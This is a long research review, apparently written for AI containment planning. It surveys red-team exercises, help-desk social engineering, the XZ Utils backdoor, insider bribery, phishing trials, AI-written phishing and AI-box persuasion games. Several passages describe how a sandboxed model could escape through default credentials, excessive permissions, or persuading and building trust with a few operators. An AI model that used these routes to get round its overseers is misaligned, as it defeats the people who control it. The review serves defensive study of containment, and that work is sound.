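In August 2026 CISA described two exercises it had run at the same time, one at a government-services organisation and one at a water operator. *Both Organisations Got Phished. Only One Noticed* (2026), published by Phishing Tackle, a company that sells phishing training, gives a detailed account. At the first organisation, the testers found a web application with default passwords, used it to send emails from an internal address, and took over four workstations. At the water operator, three people clicked a link in an ordinary phishing email.

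Each click at the water operator set off a medium-severity alert. Analysts read all three alerts and disconnected the machines after two, ten and twenty minutes, which removed the testers completely. At the government-services organisation, analysts also received alerts but acted on none of them. Thousands of false alarms filled the queue, many rated more severe than the real intrusion. Separate monitoring teams couldn't see each other's tools, and analysts had little authority to act alone. Some analysts looked into an alert on a management server, but they couldn't find out who owned the server and closed the alert as a false positive. Meanwhile, the testers were reading the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

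*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) is too generous in treating the water operator as having passed. After the analysts had shut the testers out, the operator's IT staff ran the testers' program on a chosen machine, and from there the testers took full control of the domain, as they did at the other organisation. The defenders detected and quarantined some of this later activity, according to GRC Report, but not enough to prevent the takeover. The operator's quick response therefore stopped the phishing but not an attacker with a guaranteed foothold, which a model in a sandbox also has.

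Both organisations had cloud applications with far more permissions than they needed. Neither had rules restricting how accounts used by programs rather than people could log in, and CISA's red team has never come across an organisation with such rules. AI agents often run under such accounts.

Cybersecurity Dive reported on an older exercise, from 2022, in which a CISA team used phishing to reach workstations at separate sites of a large organisation, which did not detect most of what the team did next. CISA (2024) describes another older exercise, in which testers attacked a federal agency in two ways in parallel. A known flaw in an unpatched web server gave them complete control of one part of the network, but they had no credentials to go further. Phishing got them into the Windows network, where they found unsecured administrator credentials. Across the five organisations, phishing gave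 access at four and a software flaw at two. Five is a small sample, but the federal case shows that the value of a way in depends on what an intruder can reach from it, which shares of entry points don't measure.

### Tests of British banks

British regulators have used the CBEST programme to test important financial firms since 2014, and the European Union has a counterpart called TIBER-EU. Testers attack a firm's live systems, following scenarios based on intelligence about real attackers. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments with 469 successful "tactics", or about 36 per firm. The regulators do not publish the number of failed attempts or success rates by channel.

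CBEST testers often got in through phishing aimed at particular people or through compromised suppliers. Some help desks barely checked who was calling. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, and poorly tuned monitoring missed early stages of the attacks. The firms had nonetheless rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. They are among the organisations with the most money and the strongest legal reasons to defend themselves, so small budgets alone can't explain the weaknesses CISA finds at water utilities.

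### Which channels the rules understate

Testers work under limits that criminals ignore, and each limit pushes some channels down the ranking.

- **Bribery and threats.** Testers don't normally bribe or blackmail employees. CBEST includes scenarios with malicious insiders, but a tester who plays an insider can only find out how much damage one could do. How many employees would accept money remains unknown.
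- **Suppliers.** An organisation can consent to an attack on its own systems but not on another company's. Abuse of a trusted relationship accounts for about three of the 327 successes in CISA's chart, under 1%, while Mandiant gives compromised third parties as the entry point in 5% of its cases.
- **Risky exploits.** CISA's teams look for the easiest way in that won't disrupt operations, and they steer away from malware. An exploit that might crash a server is therefore unattractive even when it would work. A team also has little reason to spend months finding a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, if a default password will do.
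- **Telephone calls.** CISA's chart for 2023 has no separate entry for them, although voice phishing was Mandiant's second most common entry point in 2025.

Testers' habits also affect the results. A team that gets in by phishing has less reason to try the servers, so nobody learns whether the servers could have been breached too. If the first phishing emails had worked in the 2024 case, the forgotten web shell might still be undiscovered. Short engagements also favour methods that work within days.

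The effect of relying on volunteers is harder to judge, because organisations that ask for a test may take security more seriously than others or may already suspect that something is wrong. Detection probably looks better in the published exercises than it would in a real attack, at least in the 2024 case, where the attackers themselves reported how they got in.

### Why testers and criminals rank the channels differently

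The ranking in CISA's assessments is almost the reverse of the one in breach data.

| Channel | CISA's testers, fiscal year 2023 | Verizon, first known step | Mandiant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in with someone's credentials | 41% | 13% | 9% |
| Manipulating a person | Close to 40% | 22% | 17% |
| Exploiting a software flaw | 5% or 6% | 31% | 32% |

The age of CISA's figures explains little of this, because exploits already led in Mandiant's cases in 2023. Definitions explain part of the difference in the top row. CISA's valid accounts include some that testers used from inside, so it is fairer to compare them with the 39% of Verizon's breaches that involved credential abuse at any step. But definitions can't explain the differences in the other two rows. Even without valid accounts and cracked passwords, phishing outnumbers exploits in CISA's chart by roughly six to one.

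The rules against disruptive exploits probably explain some of that gap, but I would guess that more of it arises because testers, unlike criminals, can't choose their targets.

Suppose 2% of organisations run a server with a certain flaw. A criminal who scans 10,000 organisations finds 200 victims, which adds 200 exploits to the breach data. A tester who has to break into one particular organisation has a 2% chance of finding that flaw, and otherwise turns to passwords and emails. Exploits can therefore rank higher in breach data than in authorised tests, and both rankings can be right about the same organisations.

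A model in a sandbox is more like the tester, since it can't look for a developer with weaker defences. Default passwords, stray keys and excessive permissions are therefore a greater concern than their share of breaches suggests, and Marchand and colleagues saw models leave a test environment through default credentials. The low figure for exploits is less applicable to models, because it comes from human testers in 2023 who had limited time, avoided anything disruptive and usually had an easier option. If a developer removes the easier options, software flaws make up a larger share of the remaining ways out.

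## Cases of entry through help desks, maintainers and insiders

Authorised tests reveal little about bribery or attackers who spend years earning a stranger's trust. Most of what we know about those methods comes from attacks that victims or police made public. The cases below involve four ways of getting in through a person: impersonating an employee, earning a trusted role, bribing someone with access, and getting hired.

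### Help-desk calls

In a criminal complaint against 19-year-old Peter Stokes, the FBI alleges that callers rang the IT help desk of a luxury-jewellery retailer on or around 12 May 2025 and pretended to be employees who needed their logins reset. Within two to three hours they allegedly had three accounts, including two belonging to IT administrators who could reach more powerful accounts. The Record quotes the complaint in *Teen suspect in Scattered Spider hacks is extradited to US*. Scattered Spider is a loose, English-speaking network of hackers, many of them teenagers when they started.

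The retailer's account recovery procedure was a telephone conversation, in which the callers asked for a new password and to have a new mobile device registered as the second login factor. Companies need a way to register a new phone for an employee who has lost the old one and can't log in. Anyone who persuades the help desk to do this gets an account on which both factors work, which defeats multi-factor authentication. An account is therefore only as secure as the weaker of its normal login and its recovery procedure.

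The calls cost very little because the group used Google Voice, an internet telephone service. After the calls it needed technical tools, and the FBI alleges that it used ngrok, a legitimate program for managing internet traffic, to keep its access to the company's data centre. The intruders stole data and demanded about $8 million. According to the Justice Department's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group "Scattered Spider" Arrested in Finland*, the retailer's security staff evicted them and the company paid no ransom, but it lost at least $2 million. The department did not explain how the staff noticed the intruders.

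A lawsuit over an earlier attack shows more of what callers and help desk agents said to each other. Clorox, the American household products maker, had outsourced its IT service desk to Cognizant, and intruders disrupted its operations in August 2023. *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that Cognizant's staff were supposed to verify callers through Clorox's identity system and notify the relevant people after any reset. Clorox alleges that they did neither. In partial transcripts described in *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (Insurance Journal, 2025), agents reset passwords without even asking for an employee number or a manager's name. One caller says he can't connect because he has no password, and the agent offers to provide one.

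Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, The Record reported. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, so the transcripts are one side's evidence in a dispute. Commentators linked the attack to Scattered Spider at the time, but SecurityWeek notes that nobody has confirmed this. If Clorox is right, both the identity check and the notice after a reset failed. The identity check depended on an agent who was under pressure to help. The notice would have alerted someone else in time to reverse the change, even if the caller had fooled the agent.

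A single password reset can also expose accounts the caller never mentioned. On 8 January 2025, Thalha Jubair, a young Londoner, allegedly tricked the US Courts network's help desk into resetting one person's password. As Fortune (2025) reported from the complaint, he used it to take over two more accounts, including a federal magistrate judge's, and the intruders then searched the judge's inbox for "subpoena" and "scattered spider". The help-desk agent had no authority over judges' email, but the authority to reset passwords was enough in practice to expose it.

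Jubair has pleaded guilty to a different attack, on Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport. In *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), the judge said the attackers combined social engineering with "sophisticated software" but did not identify whom they had deceived. The case does show how hard it can be to remove an intruder. The attack began on 31 August 2024. TfL discovered it the next day, according to CTV News, but it continued until 3 September, when TfL cut off all remote access and disconnected its systems from the internet.

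The National Crime Agency reported that all 27,000 employees then had to go to a TfL office to reset their passwords. This was slow, but if an attacker controlled employees' accounts, a reset by email or telephone could have given the attacker the new passwords. TfL had in effect replaced its recovery procedure with one that a remote caller couldn't use. The judge put the cost of the repairs at about £25 million, and the agency put losses and recovery together at £29 million.

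### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. The following spring, several accounts with little other history complained on the project's mailing list that updates were too slow and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that health problems had limited his work and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023, Jia Tan could add code directly, and soon afterwards was publishing new versions.

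The version that Jia Tan released in February 2024 contained a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely. Part of the mechanism was in the downloadable package but not in the public code repository, so a volunteer who reviewed only the repository would have missed that part.

Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident while investigating why SSH logins on a test machine used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than usual. He published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first compromised release. By then the backdoor had reached development and testing editions of several Linux distributions, including Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most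 servers run.

The attacker spent more than two years on the operation, and nobody has publicly established who it was or how much it cost. Collin had the authority to share control of the project, and he shared it with someone who by then had a good record. After that, Jia Tan could publish a release without anyone else's approval, and no routine check compared the package with the public code. The complaints from the other accounts helped by making it look as though users wanted a second maintainer. Investigators suspect, but have not proved, that the same person or group ran those accounts.

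The attack falls into several classes of failure. Winning the maintainer's trust was manipulation, and publishing the backdoor was an insider's misuse of legitimate access. No one at a company that installed the backdoored software would have deceived anyone, so a breach survey would probably have recorded a software or supplier compromise. Much of the work was also technical, since the attacker had to write a backdoor that other programmers would overlook.

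Of the four cases, XZ is the most similar to that of an AI model writing code for its developer. Such a model builds a record of good contributions by doing its job, and its reviewers may have far more code to read than Collin did. The XZ case suggests that a good record is weak evidence that the next change is safe when the contributor could have been waiting for more authority.

### Coinbase's support contractors

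In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that someone had paid several contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to collect customer data. These people already had legitimate access to customer records, which they needed to answer questions, so the attackers did not have to break a login or exploit a flaw.

The data included names, addresses, telephone numbers, partial bank details and images of identity documents, but no passwords or keys to customers' funds. The attackers wanted it so they could call customers, pose as Coinbase and persuade them to transfer their cryptocurrency. A caller who knows a customer's address and account balance is much more convincing.

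Coinbase notified the attorney general of Maine that the breach occurred on 26 December 2024 and affected 69,461 people. On 11 May 2025, 136 days later, it received an email demanding money to keep the data private. In the months before the email, its monitoring had caught some staff opening records without a business reason, and it had dismissed them. It recognised these incidents as parts of a single campaign after receiving the email. Monitoring caught individual agents only after they had looked at the records, and dismissing them could not recover the data.

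Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million the attackers demanded and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million, including repayments to customers who had been tricked. It did not publish the size of the bribes, but customers who sued TaskUs, an outsourcing company that supplied support staff, allege that one employee in India photographed records with a phone for about $200 a picture. If that is accurate, the attackers paid very little compared with the damage. Photographing a screen also gets around software that stops employees from copying files.

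The contractors in Mandiant's bribery cases sold credentials or other access, which the criminals used to steal data and attempt extortion. An insider who hands over a credential has less to do than one who collects records for months, because the outsider does the rest. The resulting login looks ordinary to investigators, so some bribery may be recorded as credential abuse.

### Employees hired under false identities

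The North Korean IT workers among the insiders Mandiant reported send their earnings to the regime. They deceive recruiters and hiring managers, who have the authority to make an outsider an employee with a company computer and working accounts. In the 2025 cases, the workers' employers included technology, finance and healthcare companies and government bodies.

The case of Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, shows how the arrangement works. A US court sentenced her in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. Employers mailed laptops to what they believed were their new employees' American addresses. Chapman kept many of these laptops running in her house, and the workers controlled them from abroad, so their connections appeared to come from the United States. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, reached 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Unlike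 the other attackers, these workers earned money from their victims from the start, so they had less reason to hurry.

KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff to recognise deception, hired one such worker in 2024 and published an account of it. The applicant passed four video interviews and a background check using an American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. The company discovered the problem when the worker's new laptop began loading malware almost as soon as it arrived. Security staff isolated the machine about 25 minutes after the first alert.

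Most of these workers are much harder to notice. Dwell time, the number of days between an attacker's arrival in a system and detection, had a median of 122 days in Mandiant's cases involving North Korean workers, and several workers went undetected for more than a year. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days, and victims discovered 41.5% of the intrusions within a week. Espionage cases also had a median of 122 days, but spies stay hidden by removing traces and imitating legitimate products, while a worker who mainly wants a salary can stay hidden by doing the job.

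The 122 days probably understate how long such workers last, because Mandiant can measure dwell time only for those who were caught. The figure leaves out workers who are still in their jobs and those who resigned before anyone became suspicious. It also measures how long the employer left a worker's access in place, which may be much longer than the worker needed to do harm. An intruder who breaks in may spend the first weeks looking for a way to reach valuable data, but an employee can have useful access on the first day.

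An AI model that did its assigned work well would look just as ordinary. A developer can record far more of what a model does than an employer can record about an employee, but those records help only if somebody knows what to look for in them. KnowBe4 caught its worker quickly because he did something conspicuous.

### Whether one person could grant the access

These attacks may have succeeded because the person targeted could grant access alone, or because a recovery procedure bypassed a strong login. This explanation fits some of the cases better than others.

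| Case | Could one person grant the access? | Did recovery bypass the login? | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk calls | Yes, the agent who answered | Yes | Some, to keep and extend access |
| XZ Utils | Yes, the maintainer | No | A great deal |
| Coinbase | Yes, each bribed agent could copy records | No | Almost none |
| North Korean workers | Often not, since several people approve a hire | No | Some, to control a distant laptop |

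The help-desk cases fit both parts of the explanation, and XZ Utils fits the first. Coinbase fits only loosely, because the support agents passed on information they were allowed to see and did not give anyone else an account.

The hiring cases fit the theory least well. KnowBe4 held four interviews and ran a background check, but every step relied on the same stolen identity, so a fifth interviewer would probably have been convinced too. Requiring two people to approve a decision therefore helps most when the second person checks something the first did not, for example by calling an employee back on a number already on file. Two operators who approve a model's request after reading the same persuasive message are in much the same position as KnowBe4's interviewers.

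Most help desks let one agent reset a password, and many open-source projects have a single maintainer. Finding such sole authority in organisations that suffered a breach does not show that it caused the breach, because organisations that escaped usually have it too. The cases show how an attacker can use sole authority, but measuring how much risk it adds would require comparing otherwise similar organisations with and without it.

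### Attempts that never became cases

We can't tell from these cases how often the method works. In the Justice Department's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*, prosecutors link Jubair and his associates to about 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025 and more than $115 million in ransom payments. According to The Record, nearly all the attacks described in the complaint began with a call asking a help desk to reset a password. The prosecutors did not say how many calls failed.

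Suppose each of the 120 intrusions needed one successful call. If half of all calls worked, the group made 240 of them, or about six a month. If one in 50 worked, it made 6,000, or about 150 a month. A few people could make that many calls in either case. The list of victims would look the same, even though help desks would have turned away half of the impostors' calls in the first case and 98% in the second.

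The total is also uncertain because "Scattered Spider" refers to a style of attack as much as to a group. In *Scattered Spider duo sentenced to prison over TfL hack* (2026), the security company Intel 471 warns that observers have credited the group with almost any incident that resembled its work, and that dozens of other people have adopted its methods. A count of incidents under that name can therefore include attacks by several groups.

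Cases also become public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. Clorox published transcripts because it was suing a contractor. Much of what the judge knew about the TfL attack came from videos one of the attackers had recorded. Companies that lose little, or never discover that an employee took a bribe, have no reason to publish anything. The public cases therefore probably involve higher losses than usual, and their attackers may be more careless than those who avoided arrest.

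Failed attempts occasionally become public. In April 2024, shortly after the XZ backdoor was discovered, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, announced that it had received a series of suspicious emails. The senders asked to become maintainers of one of its projects, despite little prior involvement in it, so that they could fix unspecified vulnerabilities. The foundation gave none of them privileged access. It recognised the approach partly because the XZ case had just shown what such a request could lead to. A project that received similar emails in 2022 would have had less reason to refuse.

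## Field experiments on phishing and staff training

Many employers send fake phishing emails to their own staff and record who clicks. A few have also chosen at random who receives training, which makes it possible to measure how much the training helps.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly simulated phishing campaigns at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, between January and October 2023. The campaigns covered 19,789 employees and used ten emails. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in a fake email landed on a training page. The page was either static text or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email they had just received. In the fifth group,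 the link led to an error page that didn't mention phishing. The hospital set its email filters to let the messages through, so the results describe how people respond to emails that reach their inbox.

Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. This difference is very unlikely to be chance with so many participants, but it is much smaller than the effect of the lure, the story used to get a click. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice that their Outlook account had been suspended, while 30.8% clicked on a message about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation email, which fooled 31% of the untrained group and 30% to 32% of each trained group.

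The hospital also requires a security course every year. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

The training pages did so little partly because people hardly read them. Over half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than others assigned the same kind of training. They may simply have been more conscientious, though Ho and colleagues point out that completing a static page brought no such benefit. Each additional static page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of a later click, but that result is hard to interpret because only people who click repeatedly get the chance to complete several pages.

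### Other training trials

An earlier, longer experiment had already cast doubt on this kind of training. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw an optional training page after clicking. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. The researchers suggested that some employees may have taken the page as a sign that the company's systems had protected them. According to Ho and colleagues, a smaller follow-up by Lain and others, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), did find a small benefit. But employees who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well, so the benefit probably came from being reminded that phishing exists.

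In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) repeated the test with 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and concluded that the training does not work.

Tóth (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reports a much better result. Over 12 months, 20 organisations sent more than 13,000 fake emails to over 1,300 employees, and the rate of successful compromise halved within six months of continuous training. Frequent practice may work better than an occasional training page that people often don't read. However, a fall over time is evidence for training only if untrained people who receive the same emails don't improve as much. At UC San Diego Health, the most effective lure drew 17 times as many clicks as the least effective, so an organisation could halve its click rate by accident if the emails it sent later in the year were easier to recognise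 as fake.

*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at a large Norwegian hospital that tried to influence staff before a phishing email arrived, rather than teach them afterwards. Some staff answered a questionnaire containing a message meant to make them uncomfortable about the gap between their beliefs about security and their behaviour. When a fake phishing email arrived later, 14 of the 32 people who had seen the message clicked (44%), compared with 22 of the 34 who had answered a questionnaire without it (65%). With groups this small, the result is compatible with anything from a slight increase in clicks to a fall of more than 40 percentage points. Among the 753 staff who had answered neither questionnaire, 53% clicked.

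The larger randomised trials are more persuasive than the exceptions. The usual training probably helps a little, but an attacker can cancel the benefit with a more convincing story.

### Clicking, entering a password and reporting

Ho and colleagues recorded clicks on phishing links, but not whether anyone entered a password or reported the email. Most phishing attacks need more than a click. Many links lead to a false login page, where the victim still has to type a password, and a colleague who reports the email may get it removed before anyone does so.

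*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 phishing campaigns in which an American research university sent 192,840 emails to 19,341 faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%. In the campaigns that asked for a password, the rate of handing one over was 3.0%. The password rate comes from fewer campaigns, so it doesn't show that exactly one clicker in four gives up a password, but a click rate clearly overstates the number of stolen credentials.

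Employees who had clicked on one phishing email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next one, compared with 9% for those who had not. Using statistical models, Hydari and colleagues attributed most of this repetition to lasting differences between people rather than to the click itself and the training page that followed. The click and the page together raised the chance of another click by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect.

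Reporting was much more consistent. Employees who had reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had not. A few dependable reporters can be enough, because one early report can protect everyone who hasn't yet opened the message. Lain and colleagues found that some employees report quickly enough for this to work against mass mailings.

### Why a low click rate doesn't protect a large organisation

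According to Verizon, the median click rate in phishing simulations is 40% higher on phones, by voice call or text message, than by email. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the medians as 2% for phones and 1.4% for email. The page is an announcement by Keepnet, which sells phone simulations and supplied some of the data. In *2026 Verizon DBIR*, Keepnet's chief executive, Ucar (2026), infers that an employee is about 40% more likely to fall for a call than for an email, all else equal. Other factors probably differed, since the phone figure comes from 35 campaigns that mix calls with texts, and the companies that run such tests are unusual.

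Both rates are low, but small chances add up quickly, as the earlier example of 500 employees and five operators showed. If each of *n* recipients independently clicks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance of at least one submitted password, or of at least one report, when *p* is the rate for that action.

| What a recipient does | Rate | At least one of 5 | At least one of 50 | At least one of 500 |
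|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on an email (Verizon's median) | 1.4% | 7% | 51% | 99.9% |
| Falls for a call or text (Verizon's median) | 2% | 10% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| Enters a password (Hydari and colleagues) | 3.0% | 14% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| Clicks on the vacation email (Ho and colleagues) | 30.8% | 84% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Reports the email (Hydari and colleagues) | 5.6% | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

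If the median email goes to 500 people, at least one is almost certain to click, and seven would click on average. Training can't change these odds much. If it lowered the click rate from 12% to 10.3%, an improvement the size of the one at UC San Diego Health, the chance of at least one click among 50 people would fall from 99.8% to 99.6%. Among five people, it would fall from 47% to 42%.

The formula assumes that recipients act independently, but clicks on the same email are correlated. A filter may catch every copy, or the first person to open the email may warn the rest. Clicks therefore bunch together in some campaigns and are absent from others, so the chance of at least one click is lower than in the table.

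Clicks are also not independent when the same people receive many emails. Employees at UC San Diego Health received about seven and a half emails each, and the totals for each lure imply that they clicked on 12.7% of them. If every email had that chance of working on any employee, about 64% of employees would have clicked at least once. In fact, 56% did. Some people were more resistant than others, but the differences were far too small to make the rest of the calculation misleading. Only 9.7% had clicked after the first month, and hundreds of employees who avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

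### Emails and calls produced by AI

Researchers were automating personalised phishing well before today's language models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a tool that Seymour and Tully presented in 2018, which chose promising targets and wrote messages based on their social media posts. In one experiment, between 30% and 66% of recipients clicked.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, from late 2024, is the best-known comparison of AI and human phishing emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and randomly assigned them to four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote without help, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work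 before the emails were sent.

The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance, but the tie between the AI and the experts is less certain. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rates for the AI and the experts could differ by more than 25 points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. The participants had signed up expecting "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card or donation, which probably made them more willing to click than an employee who receives an unexpected message at work. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email.

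The saving in labour is clearer than the difference in persuasiveness. When the researchers did the AI's work by hand for four targets, they needed about 34 minutes per target, mostly to find information about the person. The automated version cost about four cents per email. At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, the manual version would cost $17, more than 400 times as much. Automation saves less compared with a template like the experts' email, which one person can write once and send to everyone.

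Later studies have not repeated the comparison with experts on a larger scale. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reported that AI-written emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers, or about 12 people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails based on people's public social media posts with real phishing samples. Participants rated the AI-written emails 4.17 for realism on average and the real phishing samples 3.77. They were also less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal or came from a more credible sender. But the researchers had asked participants to judge the emails, and someone looking for signs of fraud may behave differently from someone clearing an inbox. The 54% therefore remains the most useful click rate for tailored AI emails, although it comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations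 behind the models of late 2026. Current models can probably write at least as well.

The evidence on telephone calls is thinner. Calls succeed more often than emails, but each one has traditionally required a human caller. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system built from commercial AI services that conducts the whole call and tries to extract sensitive information. The researchers tested it on four groups of volunteers, giving each group a more detailed warning about voice phishing than the last. This design can show whether warnings help, but not whether an AI caller is more convincing than a human one, because an AI made all the calls.

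### How much applies to a few AI operators

A developer who lets only five people change a model's access greatly reduces the chance that someone with that access will click on a generic phishing email. But Verizon's median click rate describes generic emails, and an attacker with only five targets has time to study each of them. At the 54% click rate that Heiding and colleagues measured for personalized emails, the chance that at least one of five people clicks is 98%. The quality of the message therefore matters much more with five recipients than with 500, where somebody will click even if the email is generic.

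Automation, by contrast, matters less for a small group of targets. Researching and writing to five people by hand would take under three hours, which any serious human attacker could spare. AI makes the largest difference where tailoring each message used to take too long, as with a company's entire staff.

The university data suggest that a phishing test is a poor way to choose operators who are hard to fool. Excluding everyone who clicked on one email would have lowered the click rate on the next only from about 11% to 9%. Selecting people who report suspicious messages looks more promising. At the average reporting rate, there is only a 25% chance that at least one of five recipients will report an email, so a small group loses much of the protection that a large workforce gets from its most alert members. If all five had reported the previous test email, and each then reported the next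 at the observed rate of 43%, that chance would be 94%. When choosing operators, I would give more weight to a history of reporting than to a history of not clicking, though nobody has tested whether people who report phishing also report a model's odd requests.

The greatest uncertainty is whether an operator's decision resembles an employee's click. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, participants most often became suspicious because of the sender. An operator already knows the model and expects messages from it, so that warning sign is missing. The harmful action may also be approving a reasonable-looking request, which phishing-resistant login would not prevent. Operators know they are dealing with a model, but this helps less if they have to approve hundreds of requests a day, because multitasking and a heavy mental load make people much worse at detecting phishing, as Hydari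 and colleagues note.

A model can also build trust over many conversations, which a single email can't do. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants talked with a human and an AI for a week without knowing that one of them was an AI. Afterward, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's.

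## Experiments on persuasion by AI and the human gatekeeper

The phishing experiments provide little evidence about a persuader the operator already works with. Writers on AI safety have argued about that case since at least 2002. One side holds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could talk its way out of any container, because somebody has to be able to open it and the AI only needs to persuade that person to. The other side replies that a person can always refuse.

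### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who takes the first view, tried to settle the matter by role-play. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, the only person who could release it. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky promised the gatekeeper $10 for holding out in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July, but both gatekeepers let him out.

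Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper means it. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking and can't consult anyone. Neither player may reveal anything except the result. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that onlookers couldn't read the winning argument and decide that it would never have worked on them, but it also means nobody else can tell why the gatekeepers gave in.

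Yudkowsky later played three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. Even if the players had been a random sample, that record would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players were volunteers, and they all faced the same opponent. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

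Reports from later players add little. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, describes one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is another player's account of letting the AI out. A gatekeeper who simply refuses for two hours has much less to write about, so the published games probably overrepresent releases.

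The games are evidence against the claim that nobody determined to refuse could be persuaded in two hours. They can't show how often persuasion would succeed in a laboratory, where conditions would be different. A real operator would be harder to persuade in some ways, because they can end the conversation or ask a colleague, and could lose their career by giving in. But a real AI could use trickery, which the rules exclude, and it might have months instead of two hours.

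### Screening and training a few operators

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) gives the most practical reason for optimism. Most research on human error in security is about laypeople or staff spread across a large company. But only a handful of people need direct contact with a contained AI, so a developer can choose and train them carefully.

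They still thought the problem was hard. Those few people could face far cleverer trickery than ordinary employees do, and the stress of such high stakes would make mistakes more likely. An employee might release the system for ideological reasons, and a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. A capable system might also be able to make real offers or threats. Its messages might reach people outside the trained group, who wouldn't know which harmless-looking technical actions matter.

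Screening and training don't reduce that last risk unless the developer also controls who can see the system's output. They also depend on a test that predicts who will resist, and such tests seem weak, judging by the university phishing data. Babcock and colleagues noted that nobody had yet explored countermeasures to the strategies seen in the AI-box games, or how people might be led to open a container by accident. They suggest preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. That would also make it harder for a model to build a relationship with an operator, though the model would be less useful to the researchers without this information.

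### Trials comparing models with people

Researchers now have much better evidence on whether models are more persuasive than people. As recently as mid-2025, the two seemed about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. That average covers a lot of variation. Some of the studies used single messages written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, while others used live conversations with models from 2024 and 2025.

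One of the seven paid both the human persuaders and the people they tried to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. The rest chatted with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without being told which, and their partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

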